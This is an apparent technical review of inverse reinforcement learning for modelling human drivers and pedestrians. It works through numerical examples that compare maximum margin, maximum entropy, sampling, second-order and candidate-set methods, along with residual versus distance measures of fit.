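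When no weights explain the demonstrations, though, the normalisation can affect the answer. Suppose a driver can take A, B or a new route with time and risk features (2, 2), but takes a slightly worse variant with features (2.4, 2.6). Among non-negative weights that sum to 1, the smallest gap is 0.45, at (0.75, 0.25), so time seems to matter three times as much as risk. If the driver behaves the same way but risk is measured in units twice as large, all the risk figures halve and the smallest gap is at (1/7, 6/7). In the old units, this means that risk matters three times as much as time.

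*A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* scales all the features to the same magnitude before fitting, so the result no longer depends on whether speed is in metres per second or kilometres per hour. The result can still depend on which recordings set the scale, so the same driver could get different weights in a different dataset.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, take another approach. They want the demonstration r* to beat every alternative by a margin that is larger for alternatives that resemble it less. If M(r) is the margin required against trajectory r, the basic version of their method minimises

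θ·f(r*) − min over r of [θ·f(r) − M(r)] + (λ/2)|θ|²,

averaged over the demonstrations. On a map, M(r) can be the number of places that r visits and the demonstration does not. The last term penalises long weight vectors, which could otherwise satisfy any margin just by scaling up. Without M and λ, the expression would be the suboptimality gap. With M, zero weights are no longer free, because the expression at θ = 0 equals the largest margin.

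When many weights explain a demonstration, the margin determines which are chosen. For the driver who always takes A, suppose the required margin over every other route is 1 and the weights must be non-negative. The shortest weight vector that achieves this is (0.4, 0), which puts no weight on risk. A is faster but riskier than C, so any weight on risk shrinks A's margin over C. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues instead propose the "incenter", the weight vector farthest in angle from the boundary of the set of weights that explain the data. If non-negativity also counts as a boundary, the incenter puts about 2.4 times as much weight on time as on risk. Route A is optimal under both weight vectors, so the driver's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

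For the driver who takes C, a margin helps only if it varies between routes. If it is 1 for A, B and D, zero weights are still the only minimiser. If D resembles C much less than the others do and has a margin of 4, the best weights are (0.5, 0.5), provided λ is small. These weights correctly give D a high cost, but A and B still have lower costs than C, so a planner using these weights never takes the driver's route. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also relax the incenter for demonstrations that no single cost explains, and show that in special cases this leads to the same kind of large-margin method.

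Ratliff and colleagues update the weights much as the 2015 algorithm does, except that they subtract the margin from each alternative's cost before finding the lowest-cost one. They prove that with a small constant step, the weights converge quickly, but only to a region around the minimum. With a step that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, the weights reach the minimum, though more slowly. A shrinking step would also reduce the swings between A and B in the 2015 algorithm, but the minimum would still be at zero.

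"Maximum Margin Planning" tested its method on outdoor robot navigation. After one example path that followed a road on a satellite image, the planner followed roads in a different part of the image, and after one that stayed among trees, it kept to the trees. The best comparison on human drivers comes from Ziebart and colleagues, who predicted the routes of 7,403 taxi trips held out of the training data. The predicted routes shared 75.3% of their distance with the real ones when the weights came from maximum margin planning, and 78.8% when they came from the maximum entropy model. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. So the margin method learned something useful from imperfect drivers, but in this test its improvement over the fastest route was only about half that of the maximum entropy model.

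### Errors when the linear model is right

So far, the trouble has come from drivers whom no linear cost explains. The approximation can also go wrong for a driver who follows the maximum entropy model exactly. Suppose a trajectory is a single number x, such as a sideways position on the road, and the features are (x − 1)² and x². With true weights of (1, 1), the cost is

(x − 1)² + x² = 2(x − 0.5)² + 0.5.

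The model then gives x a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Each feature's expected value is the squared distance from the mean plus the variance, so the expected features are (0.5, 0.5). The most likely trajectory, x = 0.5, has features of only (0.25, 0.25).

Even with unlimited data from this driver and a search that starts at the true weights, the approximate gradient is (−0.25, −0.25) instead of zero, so the search lowers both weights although they were already correct. The observed average is the midpoint between x = 0 and x = 1, which is in the interior of the hull, so the only minimiser is again zero.

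Requiring the weights to sum to 1 recovers the right answer here because random variation adds the same amount, 0.25, to both features. This constraint doesn't recover the right answer in general. For example, if we replace x² with 4x² and keep the true weights at (1, 1), the mean becomes 0.2 and the variance 0.1, which gives the following features.

| | First feature, (x − 1)² | Second feature, 4x² |
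|---|---|---|
| Most likely trajectory | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Added by random variation | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected value | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The weights with the smallest gap are now about (0.62, 0.38), so the first feature seems to matter 1.6 times as much as the second, although they matter equally. The approximation ignores random variation, so the extra 0.40 looks like evidence that the driver doesn't much mind the second feature. In real driving, jerk is probably the feature most susceptible to this error, as it is to sensor noise.

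The total effect of the variation on the cost has a simple formula when the cost is quadratic. Let d be the number of free numbers in a trajectory and H the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. The cost of r exceeds the lowest cost by

½(r − r_θ)ᵀH(r − r_θ).

Under the maximum entropy model, r is normally distributed with covariance H⁻¹, so the expected excess is half the trace of HH⁻¹, which equals d/2 for any weights.

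In the one-dimensional example, the expected cost is 1 and the lowest cost is 0.5, and the approximation neglects the difference of 0.5. For a highway trajectory with 30 free numbers, this difference would be 15 if the cost were quadratic, and only about one trajectory in a thousand would come within 5.8 of the lowest cost. The most likely trajectory is untypical because a typical one deviates from it a little in each of 30 directions, and the costs of these deviations add up. A driver whose trajectories cost on average 15 more than the lowest cost could therefore be following the linear model perfectly.

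The neglected amount matters less when the driver is more consistent. Multiplying all the weights by 100 multiplies the cost differences between trajectories by the same factor but leaves the expected excess cost at d/2. In the first example, weights of (100, 100) reduce the variance to 0.0025, and the expected features are (0.2525, 0.2525), only 1% above those of the best trajectory. The error is therefore small when the driver stays close enough to the best trajectory that the features hardly curve over the range of variation.

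The approximation also requires that no very different trajectory has nearly the same cost. If staying in lane and overtaking are about equally good, the expected features lie between those of the two manoeuvres, but the best trajectory represents only one of them. The highway algorithm largely avoids this problem by taking the desired lane from each recording. Within one such class of trajectories, Kuderer describes the pedestrian distributions as highly peaked, which favours the approximation. But a distribution that is narrow in each of 30 directions can still have an expected cost 15 above the minimum, so whether it is narrow enough depends on the size of the features.

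### The highway experiment

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard recorded real drivers on a US highway with a car that tracked the vehicles around it. The data covered about eight minutes of driving, according to Ilievski's lecture slides on the experiment, *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles for Demonstration*. The drivers changed lanes and accelerated at speeds between 20 and 30 m/s. The dataset in Kuderer's thesis contains 20 selected manoeuvres by one driver and lasts a little over three minutes. On this dataset, the weights converged after about 30 iterations.

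The evidence for the fit is a set of plots. One shows a change of two lanes to the left, and another the car speeding up from 23 to 29 m/s. In both, the trajectory planned with the learned weights is closer to the recorded one than the initial guess was. Kuderer then used the weights to control a car in a simulator, planning a new trajectory five times a second. The simulated car accelerated from 23 to 29 m/s with much the same profile as the trajectory planned offline. It also changed lanes when staying behind a slower car would have meant slowing down.

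Kuderer attributes the imperfect fit both to averaging over different manoeuvres and to observations that "do not exactly meet the optimality criteria" for any linear combination of the chosen features. Kuderer still concludes that the algorithm learns the magnitude of the quantities that contribute to comfort, such as acceleration and jerk.

Both reasons are plausible, but the approximation is a third possible cause. It would produce a mismatch even for a driver who had one fixed set of weights and followed the maximum entropy model. The experiment did not measure how much each cause contributes. It did not compare the approximate expectation with a sampled one on the same drives, and the reported results do not include how far the recorded trajectories were from optimal under the learned weights.

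It is also unclear why the weights converged. If the recorded drives are not optimal for any linear cost, no nonzero weights can make f(r_θ) equal to f̃, so the gradient never vanishes and a constant step size would eventually drive the weights towards zero. The seven steps specify neither a step size nor a normalisation. Perhaps the ratios between the weights settled while the weight vector was still slowly shrinking. The planned trajectories depend only on these ratios, so they would have stopped changing too. A decreasing step size could have had the same effect.

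The experiment also compared two users, since the aim was to learn individual styles. Ilievski objects that two users are too few, that the results include no numerical measure of comfort, and that the system did not drive a real car autonomously. Without a comfort measure, it is hard to say whether the remaining mismatch would bother a passenger. Even a clear difference between the two users' weights might not reflect different preferences. If two drivers have the same preferences but one has a less steady hand, the approximation would tend to give that driver a lower weight on jerk.

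### Acting by the most likely trajectory

Even if the weights are learned exactly, the mismatch remains when the car follows the single most likely trajectory. A planner normally chooses this trajectory because a car can follow only one at a time and there is little reason to pick a worse one at random. In the first one-dimensional example, a car with the true weights always drives at x = 0.5, so its cost is 0.5 on every trip, while the driver's averages 1. For a trajectory with 30 free numbers, the car's cost would average 15 less than the driver's.

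This may be what the owner wants if the variation comes from unsteady hands, but it is less desirable if the variation is part of the driver's style. Someone who overtakes 60% of the time and waits otherwise may get a car that always overtakes.

The feature-matching guarantee also no longer applies when the planner always takes the most likely route, because it only covers a policy that samples routes from the fitted model. For the driver who always takes C, the most likely routes under the exact fitted weights are A and B. If the planner picks A, the risk rises from 3.5 to 5 on every trip, which is a bad outcome for someone who cares mainly about risk.

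In practice, the loss can be small. Kuderer steered a robotic wheelchair by remote control in two styles, one slow and close to obstacles and the other faster and farther away. He then learned the weights by sampling and had the wheelchair drive itself along the most likely trajectory. Over ten runs in each style, it passed the obstacle at about 1 m in the first and 2 m in the second, as in the demonstrations, and at similar average speeds. The taxi predictions were less accurate. Ziebart and colleagues learned their weights without the single-trajectory approximation, but the most likely route matched at least 90% of the real one on only 53% of trips. Some of that mismatch must come from missing features and differences between drivers rather than from predicting a single route.

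One reason to use the lowest-cost trajectory during learning is that the planner will follow it anyway. In the example with 4x², the true weights put the car at x = 0.2, with features (0.64, 0.16). The approximate weights, (0.62, 0.38), put it at about x = 0.29, with features (0.51, 0.33). The driver's average features are (0.74, 0.56). The car's features are closer to these with the approximate weights, at a distance of 0.33, than with the true weights, at 0.41. But only the true weights reproduce the driver's average position of 0.2.

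Someone who only wants a car with the right amount of acceleration and jerk might therefore prefer the approximate weights, even though they don't match the driver's preferences. Ratliff and colleagues defend maximum margin planning on similar grounds. They aim to imitate the demonstrated behaviour directly, and take no position on whether the demonstrator has a reward function.

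## Sampling and local approximations compared

The most-likely-trajectory approximation is inaccurate because the features of one trajectory usually differ from the average over many. Other methods keep the average but simplify the set of trajectories it covers. Monte Carlo sampling draws trajectories at random from the model. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) approximates the cost around each demonstration by a quadratic function, so the average can be computed with a formula. Candidate-set methods average over a list of trajectories that a planner proposes.

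### Drawing trajectories from the model

Sampling from the maximum entropy model doesn't require Z(θ), the sum or integral over all trajectories. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm starts with some trajectory and repeatedly proposes random changes. In its simplest form, it accepts every change that lowers the cost and any change that raises the cost by Δ with probability exp(−Δ). In the long run, it visits trajectories in proportion to their probability.

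When a path has 30 free numbers, almost any random change makes it less smooth, so the algorithm has to take tiny steps or reject most proposals. Kuderer therefore used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (also called hybrid Monte Carlo) for pedestrians. It treats the trajectory as a ball on a surface whose height is the cost, gives the ball a random push u, and uses the gradient of the cost to simulate where it rolls. An exact simulation would conserve the total energy, θ·f(r) + ½|u|². If simulation errors raise the energy by Δ, the algorithm accepts the new trajectory with probability exp(−Δ). A single move can change the trajectory a lot and still produce a plausible one.

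In the one-dimensional example with features (x − 1)² and x² and weights of (1, 1), each feature has an expected value of 0.5. The average of 1,000 independent samples would typically be within about 0.02 of this, and more samples would bring it closer. In practice, successive samples resemble each other, so reaching the same accuracy takes more than 1,000.

This method assumes that the demonstrations are random draws from the maximum entropy model and that the features have gradients. No demonstration has to be optimal, even locally. However, accurate sampling can't correct a wrong model, so for the driver who always takes route C, the model would still assign that route a probability of only 26.3%.

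The sampler rarely crosses from paths that pass a person on the left to paths that pass on the right, because the paths in between come close to a collision. Kuderer samples only paths that pass every person and obstacle on the same sides as the demonstration did, and learns the choice of side in a separate step. The number of combinations of sides grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues) describes the same method and averages over only the combinations that the shortest routes produce. The choice of side therefore depends on a list of candidate combinations, even though the paths are sampled.

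### Judging whether pedestrians look human

Kuderer recorded three people with a motion capture system. They read and memorised newspaper articles posted at numbered places in a room, which kept them from thinking about walking. At a signal, they all walked to their next article and often had to avoid each other. Kuderer learned one model from these recordings by sampling and another with the most-likely-trajectory approximation, using the method from *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012). A third model, called social forces, treats pedestrians as particles attracted by their goals and repelled by obstacles.

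Ten judges each watched 40 animations and decided whether each showed real people or a machine's output.

| Source of the animation | Judged human |
|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% |
| Sampling | 68% |
| Most-likely-trajectory approximation | 40% |
| Social forces | 35% |

The sampling method looked significantly more human than either of the other two models in a one-sided paired t-test at the 95% confidence level. Kretzschmar and colleagues report the same percentages, but they describe the recordings as showing four people and add that the animations came equally from the four sources. That makes about 100 judgements per source. If these were independent, the gap of 28 points between sampling and the approximation would be about four standard errors, the gap of 11 points between real people and sampling less than two, and the gap of 5 points between the approximation and social forces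 less than one.

Each judge made 40 judgements, so the judgements weren't fully independent. The t-test compared the percentage of judges who thought each trajectory was human, so it doesn't show that ten other judges would agree. Three or four walkers are also too few to represent pedestrians in general.

According to Kuderer, the reason for switching to sampling was that the approximation handles non-optimal demonstrations poorly. Kretzschmar and colleagues explain that it underestimates the features and so makes the modeled people pass on very unlikely sides. This fits the way the approximation shrinks the weights. In the four-route example, weights of (1, 1) make the worst route, D, only 0.25% as likely as A, but weights of (0.1, 0.1) make it 55% as likely. The experiment may exaggerate the approximation's effect, though, because the newer method also learns the choice of side separately.

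Kretzschmar and colleagues also tested the methods on situations held out of the training data, from their own recordings and from 12 minutes of data on pedestrians at a hotel entrance. Their plots show smaller position errors for sampling than for the approximation, social forces or a collision-avoidance method. All the methods received each person's final position in advance, so the errors don't reflect uncertainty about where people were going.

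### Expanding the cost around a demonstration

Let g be the gradient of the cost at the demonstration r*, H the matrix of second derivatives there, and n the number of free numbers. Levine and Koltun approximate the cost of any other trajectory r by

θ·f(r*) + gᵀ(r − r*) + ½(r − r*)ᵀH(r − r*).

This turns Z(θ) into an integral with a known formula, and the log-likelihood of the demonstration becomes

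log p(r*) ≈ −½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (n/2) log 2π.

Levine and Koltun use rewards instead of costs, which reverses the signs of g and H. The term ½gᵀH⁻¹g is the amount by which the demonstration's cost exceeds the minimum of the quadratic approximation, so it is a local estimate of the suboptimality gap. The estimate is zero if the demonstration passes the gradient test. A nonzero gradient lowers the likelihood of the weights but doesn't rule them out. The log det H term favours weights that make the cost rise steeply around the demonstration.

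That term also keeps the weights from shrinking to zero. Multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the estimated gap by s and adds (n/2) log s to the log-likelihood. The s that maximizes the likelihood makes the average estimated gap n/2, which is also the expected excess cost under the maximum entropy model when the cost is quadratic.

Suppose a driver produces x = 0.2 on one day and x = 0.8 on the next, and the features are again (x − 1)² and x². No nonzero weights make both trajectories optimal, because x = 0.2 requires x² to have four times the weight of (x − 1)², and x = 0.8 requires the reverse. The most-likely-trajectory approximation would push both weights towards zero. The second-order method gives each feature a weight of about 2.78, which implies a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the distance of each demonstration from the mean. The method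 is exact here because the cost is quadratic.

With other costs, the method assumes that each demonstration is close to a local optimum. Levine and Koltun present this as an advantage over assuming global optimality, since a skilled driver might take every turn perfectly and still follow a poor route. In their simulated navigation tests, the method recovered a reward that led to the right behaviour from paths that were only locally optimal. A standard maximum entropy method on a grid did not, however many examples it had. But when demonstrations are globally optimal, the second-order method does not use the information they contain about the rejected alternatives. Like the gradient test, it can't compare route C with A and B if they are separate roads.

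Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, object that real drivers rarely meet the optimality requirement. The formula allows any gradient, but the approximation tends to get worse the further the demonstration is from a local optimum, because the curvature there may differ from the curvature where most of the probability lies. If the cost curves downwards in some direction, the integral doesn't exist. Levine and Koltun handle this by adding an artificial feature that curves upwards in every direction and gradually reducing its weight to zero.

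Their human data came from a driving simulator. They used sixteen 13-second examples of three styles and compared the learned driving with held-out human drives from the same starting positions. "Close" in the table means within two car lengths.

| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time close behind others | Time close in front of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
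| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgating | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgating | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

Levine and Koltun describe the statistics as similar, and the driving styles are easy to tell apart. But the learned tailgater drove 15% slower than the human one, and the learned evasive driver spent 60% longer close behind other cars. These statistics can also match when the paths differ. The experiment used a non-linear reward, so it doesn't show how well a weighted sum would fit the same drives.

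### Averaging over a planner's proposals

Candidate-set methods replace the integral over all trajectories with a sum over K candidates, r_1 to r_K:

p(r*) ≈ exp(−θ·f(r*)) / [exp(−θ·f(r_1)) + … + exp(−θ·f(r_K))].

The gradient is still the expected features minus the observed ones, but the expectation covers only the candidates. If the candidates don't depend on the weights, a program can compute their features once and reuse them throughout the search. The method doesn't require demonstrations to be optimal, but it assumes the candidates include the person's choice and represent the alternatives they had.

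Suppose the driver always takes C, but the planner proposes only A and B. At equal weights, the candidates' features average (3, 3), while the driver's are (3.5, 3.5). Because the driver's time and risk are both above these averages, the search lowers both weights. The averages don't change, so the weights keep falling and soon become negative. Once both are below −0.69, the formula gives C a "probability" above 1. Adding C to the candidates would keep its probability below 1, but C would then be a corner of the hull, so the weights would still fall until a penalty stopped them.

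If the planner also proposes D, both weights settle at 0.153, the same as in the full model, and the features match. But the model now predicts A or B on five trips out of six, D on the other, and never C.

Jerk causes this problem in real data. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) used smooth polynomial curves as candidates and found that their jerk could hardly match that of the noisy human trajectories. The paper replaced each human trajectory with a polynomial that has the same initial state and end condition. This makes the comparison fairer but discards most of what the driver did in between.

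Another solution is to replace the human path with the nearest candidate. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) generates 10 to 30 candidates and chooses the one whose endpoint is closest to the driver's. If the candidate nearest to C is A, the algorithm trains as if the driver always took A. It can fit this behavior perfectly, so the mismatch disappears from the training data even though the model is wrong about the real driver.

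A longer list of trajectories reduces the error. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) used a planner that produces about 4,000 trajectories each time it replans. They chose the trajectories closest to the human one in position and heading. They excluded moments when none was close enough, because they considered the driver to be outside the automated vehicle's limits at those moments. Excluding them may also remove the behaviour that is hardest to explain. The planner discards unpromising trajectories as it searches, so the list depends on the initial weights. The chosen trajectories were on average 7% closer to the human ones when an expert had tuned those weights than when the weights were random.

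Uneven lists cause a different bias. Suppose a driver stays in lane half the time and overtakes half the time, and the planner proposes nine nearly identical ways to stay in lane and one way to overtake. At equal costs, the model predicts staying in lane 90% of the time. To match the driver, the model has to lower the cost of overtaking by log 9, or about 2.2, although the driver doesn't prefer overtaking. Wu and colleagues divide the space of features into equal bins and resample so that each bin contains roughly the same number of candidates. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses importance sampling, which divides each candidate's term in the sum by the probability of proposing it. Neither correction helps with kinds of trajectories that the planner never proposes.

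### Results on recorded drives

In their highway study, Huang, Wu and Lv tested 100 vehicles from the NGSIM recordings, half of which changed lanes. For each vehicle, they used 35 five-second stretches to fit the weights and 15 to test them. The 2022 study used 2,246 test scenes of city driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Both studies measured the distance from the end of the human path to the nearest endpoint among the model's three most likely trajectories, or to the endpoint of its only trajectory if it produced just one.

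| Data | Model | Guesses | Final position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Weighted sum, separate weights for each driver | 3 | 2.07 m |
| Highway | Weighted sum, same weights for everyone | 3 | 2.68 m |
| Highway | Rules for following and changing lanes | 1 | 4.50 m |
| Highway | Constant velocity | 1 | 4.99 m |
| City | Weighted sum | 3 | 2.78 m |
| City | Neural network that scores the candidates | 3 | 2.91 m |
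| City | Neural network that predicts speed and lane directly | 1 | 5.66 m |
| City | Rules for following and changing lanes | 1 | 7.59 m |

The extra guesses exaggerate the advantage over the single-trajectory models. In the fairer comparison, between the two models that score candidates in the city, the weighted sum did slightly better than the neural network.

Errors remained in city driving even when the planner knew exactly how the surrounding traffic would move. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute these errors to the coarse set of candidate paths and to the linear cost. Measuring the distance from each human path to its nearest candidate would show how much of the error no choice of weights could remove.

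The highway study shows that assumptions about a candidate manoeuvre's consequences can also bias the weights. Normally, the simulation let other cars brake in response to a candidate manoeuvre. When the researchers made those cars follow their recorded paths instead, some feasible manoeuvres appeared to cause crashes. With separate weights for each driver, the error fell from 1.57 to 1.53 m on the training data but rose from 2.07 to 2.15 m on the test data. With shared weights, the test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 m. Huang, Wu and Lv suggest that the missing manoeuvres biased the estimate of Z(θ), which improved the fit to the demonstrations but worsened the predictions.

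Rosbach and colleagues measured the distance between the planner's chosen trajectory and the human one over the whole planning horizon. Learning reduced this distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curved ones compared with random weights, but by only 22% and 4% compared with expert-tuned weights. These drives included no reactions to other traffic, so the results cover only road-following and similar behaviour.

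### Direct comparisons

Wu and colleagues compared the three approximations that can replace full sampling: their candidate-set method, the second-order method and the most-likely-trajectory method from the 2015 highway study. They used recordings of roundabouts. Where other traffic had little influence, they trained on 80 drives and tested on 33. Where one car was merging in front of another, they trained on 150 pairs of vehicles and tested on 83. The candidate-set method predicted the test drives more accurately than the other two in both settings. Averaging may not fully explain this, because the candidates were also designed using knowledge about driving, so that they avoid collisions and stay near the fastest feasible speeds.

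The 2022 city study comes closer to isolating the averaging step. It fitted the weights to the same training data with a maximum entropy method, which averages over all the candidates, and with a maximum margin method, which typically uses a single alternative. The maximum entropy method did only marginally better. Averaging may therefore matter less when the list of candidates is short and a margin, which the most-likely-trajectory approximation lacks, keeps the weights from collapsing.

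Recent work mostly concerns better ways to estimate Z(θ). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews guided cost learning, a 2016 method that reweights sampled trajectories to approximate the maximum entropy gradient. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) adjusts how much each observed trajectory counts towards Z(θ), which reduces the number of trajectories needed. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) surveys ways to predict human driving, including Levine and Koltun's approach.

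No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of the most-likely-trajectory approximation. Such a comparison would fit the same features to the same drives several times, changing only how the algorithm computes the expected features. It would use simulated drivers with known weights to measure how far each method distorts the weights, and human drives to test whether those distortions are large enough to matter.

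## Measuring how far a demonstration is from any linear optimum

Before comparing ways to fit the weights, a researcher can check whether any weights would fit. If the features and the set of feasible trajectories are convex, one linear program settles this. Its unknowns are the weights θ_i and a non-negative multiplier μ_k for each constraint g_k(r) ≤ 0 that the demonstration r* touches. The program looks for values that satisfy

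θ_1∇f_1(r*) + … + θ_m∇f_m(r*) + μ_1∇g_1(r*) + … + μ_p∇g_p(r*) = 0,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the all-zero answer. As Bečanović and colleagues explain, a solution exists exactly when the demonstration is globally optimal for some such weights, provided that at least one trajectory satisfies all the inequality constraints with room to spare. To test several demonstrations together, the program uses the same weights for all of them but separate multipliers for each.

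If the program has no solution, the theory of linear programming guarantees that some small change to the trajectory would improve every feature at once, at least to a first approximation, without breaking a constraint. This change can help explain why there is no solution. If it only smooths out jitter, the cause is probably sensor error, but if it closes a gap that the driver left for another car, a feature may be missing.

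Nearly every recorded trajectory fails the exact test, so the researcher also needs to know how badly this one fails.

### Gap, residual and distance

One measure is the smallest suboptimality gap that any weights can achieve. Another is the residual, the length of the left-hand side of the equation above. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), choose the weights and multipliers that minimise the residual. They also penalise the products μ_k g_k(r*) to keep the fit from relying on constraints that the trajectory doesn't touch. The third is the distance from the demonstration to the nearest trajectory that is optimal for some weights.

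| Measure | Computation for convex problems | Effect of changing a feature's units |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | Convex search, usually with one planning problem for each set of weights tried | Changes the value and can change the best weights |
| Smallest residual | One convex problem, no planning | Changes the value and can change the best weights |
| Smallest distance | Non-convex search, usually with one planning problem for each set of weights tried | None, apart from rescaling the weights |

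All three measures need a normalisation that excludes all-zero weights, because these make every feasible trajectory optimal and so reduce the gap, the residual and the distance to zero. The choice of normalisation can change the smallest gap and the smallest residual, but not the smallest distance, because scaling all the weights by the same positive number doesn't move the optimum. The distance does depend on how one compares trajectories. The highway splines mix positions, velocities and accelerations, so comparing positions at regular times would make more sense than comparing the 30 raw numbers.

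The best weights can differ greatly between the three measures. Suppose a driver's sideways position is x = 1.5, and the features are (x − 1)² and 0.1x². With non-negative weights that sum to 1, only positions from 0 to 1 can be optimal.

| Measure minimised | Weights | Optimal position | Distance from the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gap | (0.21, 0.79) | 0.72 | 0.78 |
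| Distance | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

The residual method leads to the worst available position. At x = 1.5, the first feature has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0.3, so the residual is smallest when all the weight is on the second. If we rescale the second feature to x², its slope becomes 3, and all three methods give the weights (1, 0).

A demonstration can have a small residual and still be far from an optimal trajectory. If the cost has a constant second derivative h in some direction and the demonstration is a distance d from the optimum in that direction, the residual is hd and the cost gap is ½hd². A residual of 0.1 corresponds to a distance of 0.001 when h is 100, but 10 when h is 0.01.

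Features such as jerk are much more sensitive to some changes in a trajectory than to others. A sideways wobble with a period of one second has a million times the average squared jerk of a wobble of the same size with a period of ten seconds. If squared jerk were the only feature, a fast wobble of one millimetre would therefore produce the same gap as a slow wobble of one metre. The slow wobble would have to be a million times as large as the fast one to produce the same residual. Slight jitter could therefore score worse on both measures than a car drifting out of its lane.

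### Bounding the distance

The distance is easier to interpret but harder to compute. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that fitting parameters by minimising distance is NP-hard in general, even when each planning problem is convex. One of their algorithms searches a fine grid of parameter values, which is practical for at most four or five parameters. For the nine features of the highway study, a grid with ten values for each of the eight ratios between weights would require solving 100 million planning problems per manoeuvre.

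The usual alternative is a bilevel search, in which an inner program finds the optimal trajectory for the current weights and an outer program adjusts the weights to bring that trajectory closer to the demonstration. The search may stop at a local minimum, so its result is only an upper bound on the smallest distance. A large distance could mean that the features are inadequate or that the search missed better weights.

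Bečanović and colleagues add a lower bound for convex quadratic costs with linear constraints. The optimality condition contains products of the unknown weights and the unknown trajectory, which make the problem non-convex. They replace each product with a separate unknown and require only that the matrix of all these products be positive semidefinite. The resulting problem is convex and allows every real solution, along with some combinations that correspond to no real trajectory, so its minimum can't be above the true one. If this lower bound exceeds the error a researcher will accept, no weights on those features can fit the demonstration within that error.

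In a toy test, Bečanović and colleagues used five quadratic costs and trajectories described by two numbers. They created 100 demonstrations by adding random noise to a point outside the set of optima. They then found each demonstration's true distance from that set by combining an exhaustive grid search with local searches.

| Method | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | 3.78 |
| True smallest distance | 4.09 |
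| Bilevel search from equal weights | 4.09 |
| Optimum chosen by the residual method | 6.98 |

The lower bound was 8% below the true value, while the residual method's optima were 71% farther away than necessary. But a local search in two dimensions is much easier than one over highway trajectories, and the test is weak evidence of how tight the lower bound would be for them. The lower bound is practical only for problems of moderate size, and several of the highway features are not quadratic.

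Whether a distance is large can be judged by comparing it with the distance that measurement error alone would cause. Suppose a driver follows an optimal trajectory exactly, and each of the 30 numbers in the recording has an independent error with standard deviation s. The optimal trajectories form a set of at most eight dimensions, so fitting the weights can absorb the error in about eight directions. The error in the remaining 22 leaves a distance of about √22·s, or 4.7s, if the set is nearly flat on that scale. A distance of 20s would therefore be evidence against the features, but 5s would not.

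### Why more data may not correct the residual method

An estimation method is statistically consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the amount of data grows. Aswani and colleagues prove that the residual method can be inconsistent even when the model is correct and the errors average to zero.

In their counterexample, a person chooses a number x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + u)x. The analyst knows u, which is equally likely to be 0 or 20, and wants to estimate θ, whose true value is 10. The best choice is 5 when u is 0. When u is 20, the minimum is at 15, which is out of range, so the person chooses 10. Each measurement is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, so the analyst sees 4, 6, 9 and 11 equally often.

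The measurements of 4 and 6 would give the right estimate on their own. But a measurement of 9 looks like a choice that stopped short of the limit, which the cost can explain only if θ is −2. A measurement of 11 is beyond the limit, and the residual method counts it as only weak evidence that the limit mattered, so it also lowers the estimate. With unlimited data, the estimate converges to 6.59. Minimising the distance gives 10, because the predicted choices, 5 and 10, equal the averages of the measurements.

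In simulations Aswani and colleagues also ran, when the best choice was always at a limit, the residual method's average error was 0.87 with 10 observations and 0.82 with 1,000, while the error from fitting by distance fell from 0.26 to about 0.001. When more of the best choices lay away from the limits, the residual method's error fell from 0.51 to 0.02. The residual method is also biased when the features have different curvatures. Random errors then add more to the residual under weights that make the cost steeper, so minimising the residual favours flatter costs.

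Fitting by the residual also did worse than fitting by distance on real choices. Aswani and colleagues modelled how people in a university building set a thermostat, trading off comfort against energy use. They fitted the model to up to 1,000 settings and tested it on 14,500 others. With 1,000 settings, the typical prediction error was about 1.5°F when they used the residual and about 1.1°F when they used distance.

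Keshavarz and colleagues obtained good predictions with the residual method in a simulation of a shopper choosing among five products. After 200 purchases, the relative error on new purchases was 6%, even though the shopper's true utility function did not have the form they fitted. But they calculated the purchases exactly, without adding noise, so the simulation did not test the method's main weakness.

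Measurement noise also makes the gap a less accurate measure of human error. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (Aswani, 2017) considers people who are only approximately optimal and shows that methods that minimise the suboptimality of the measured data can overestimate how suboptimal the people are. The noise makes the recorded choices worse than the real ones. A large gap in a noisy recording may therefore come mostly from sensor noise.

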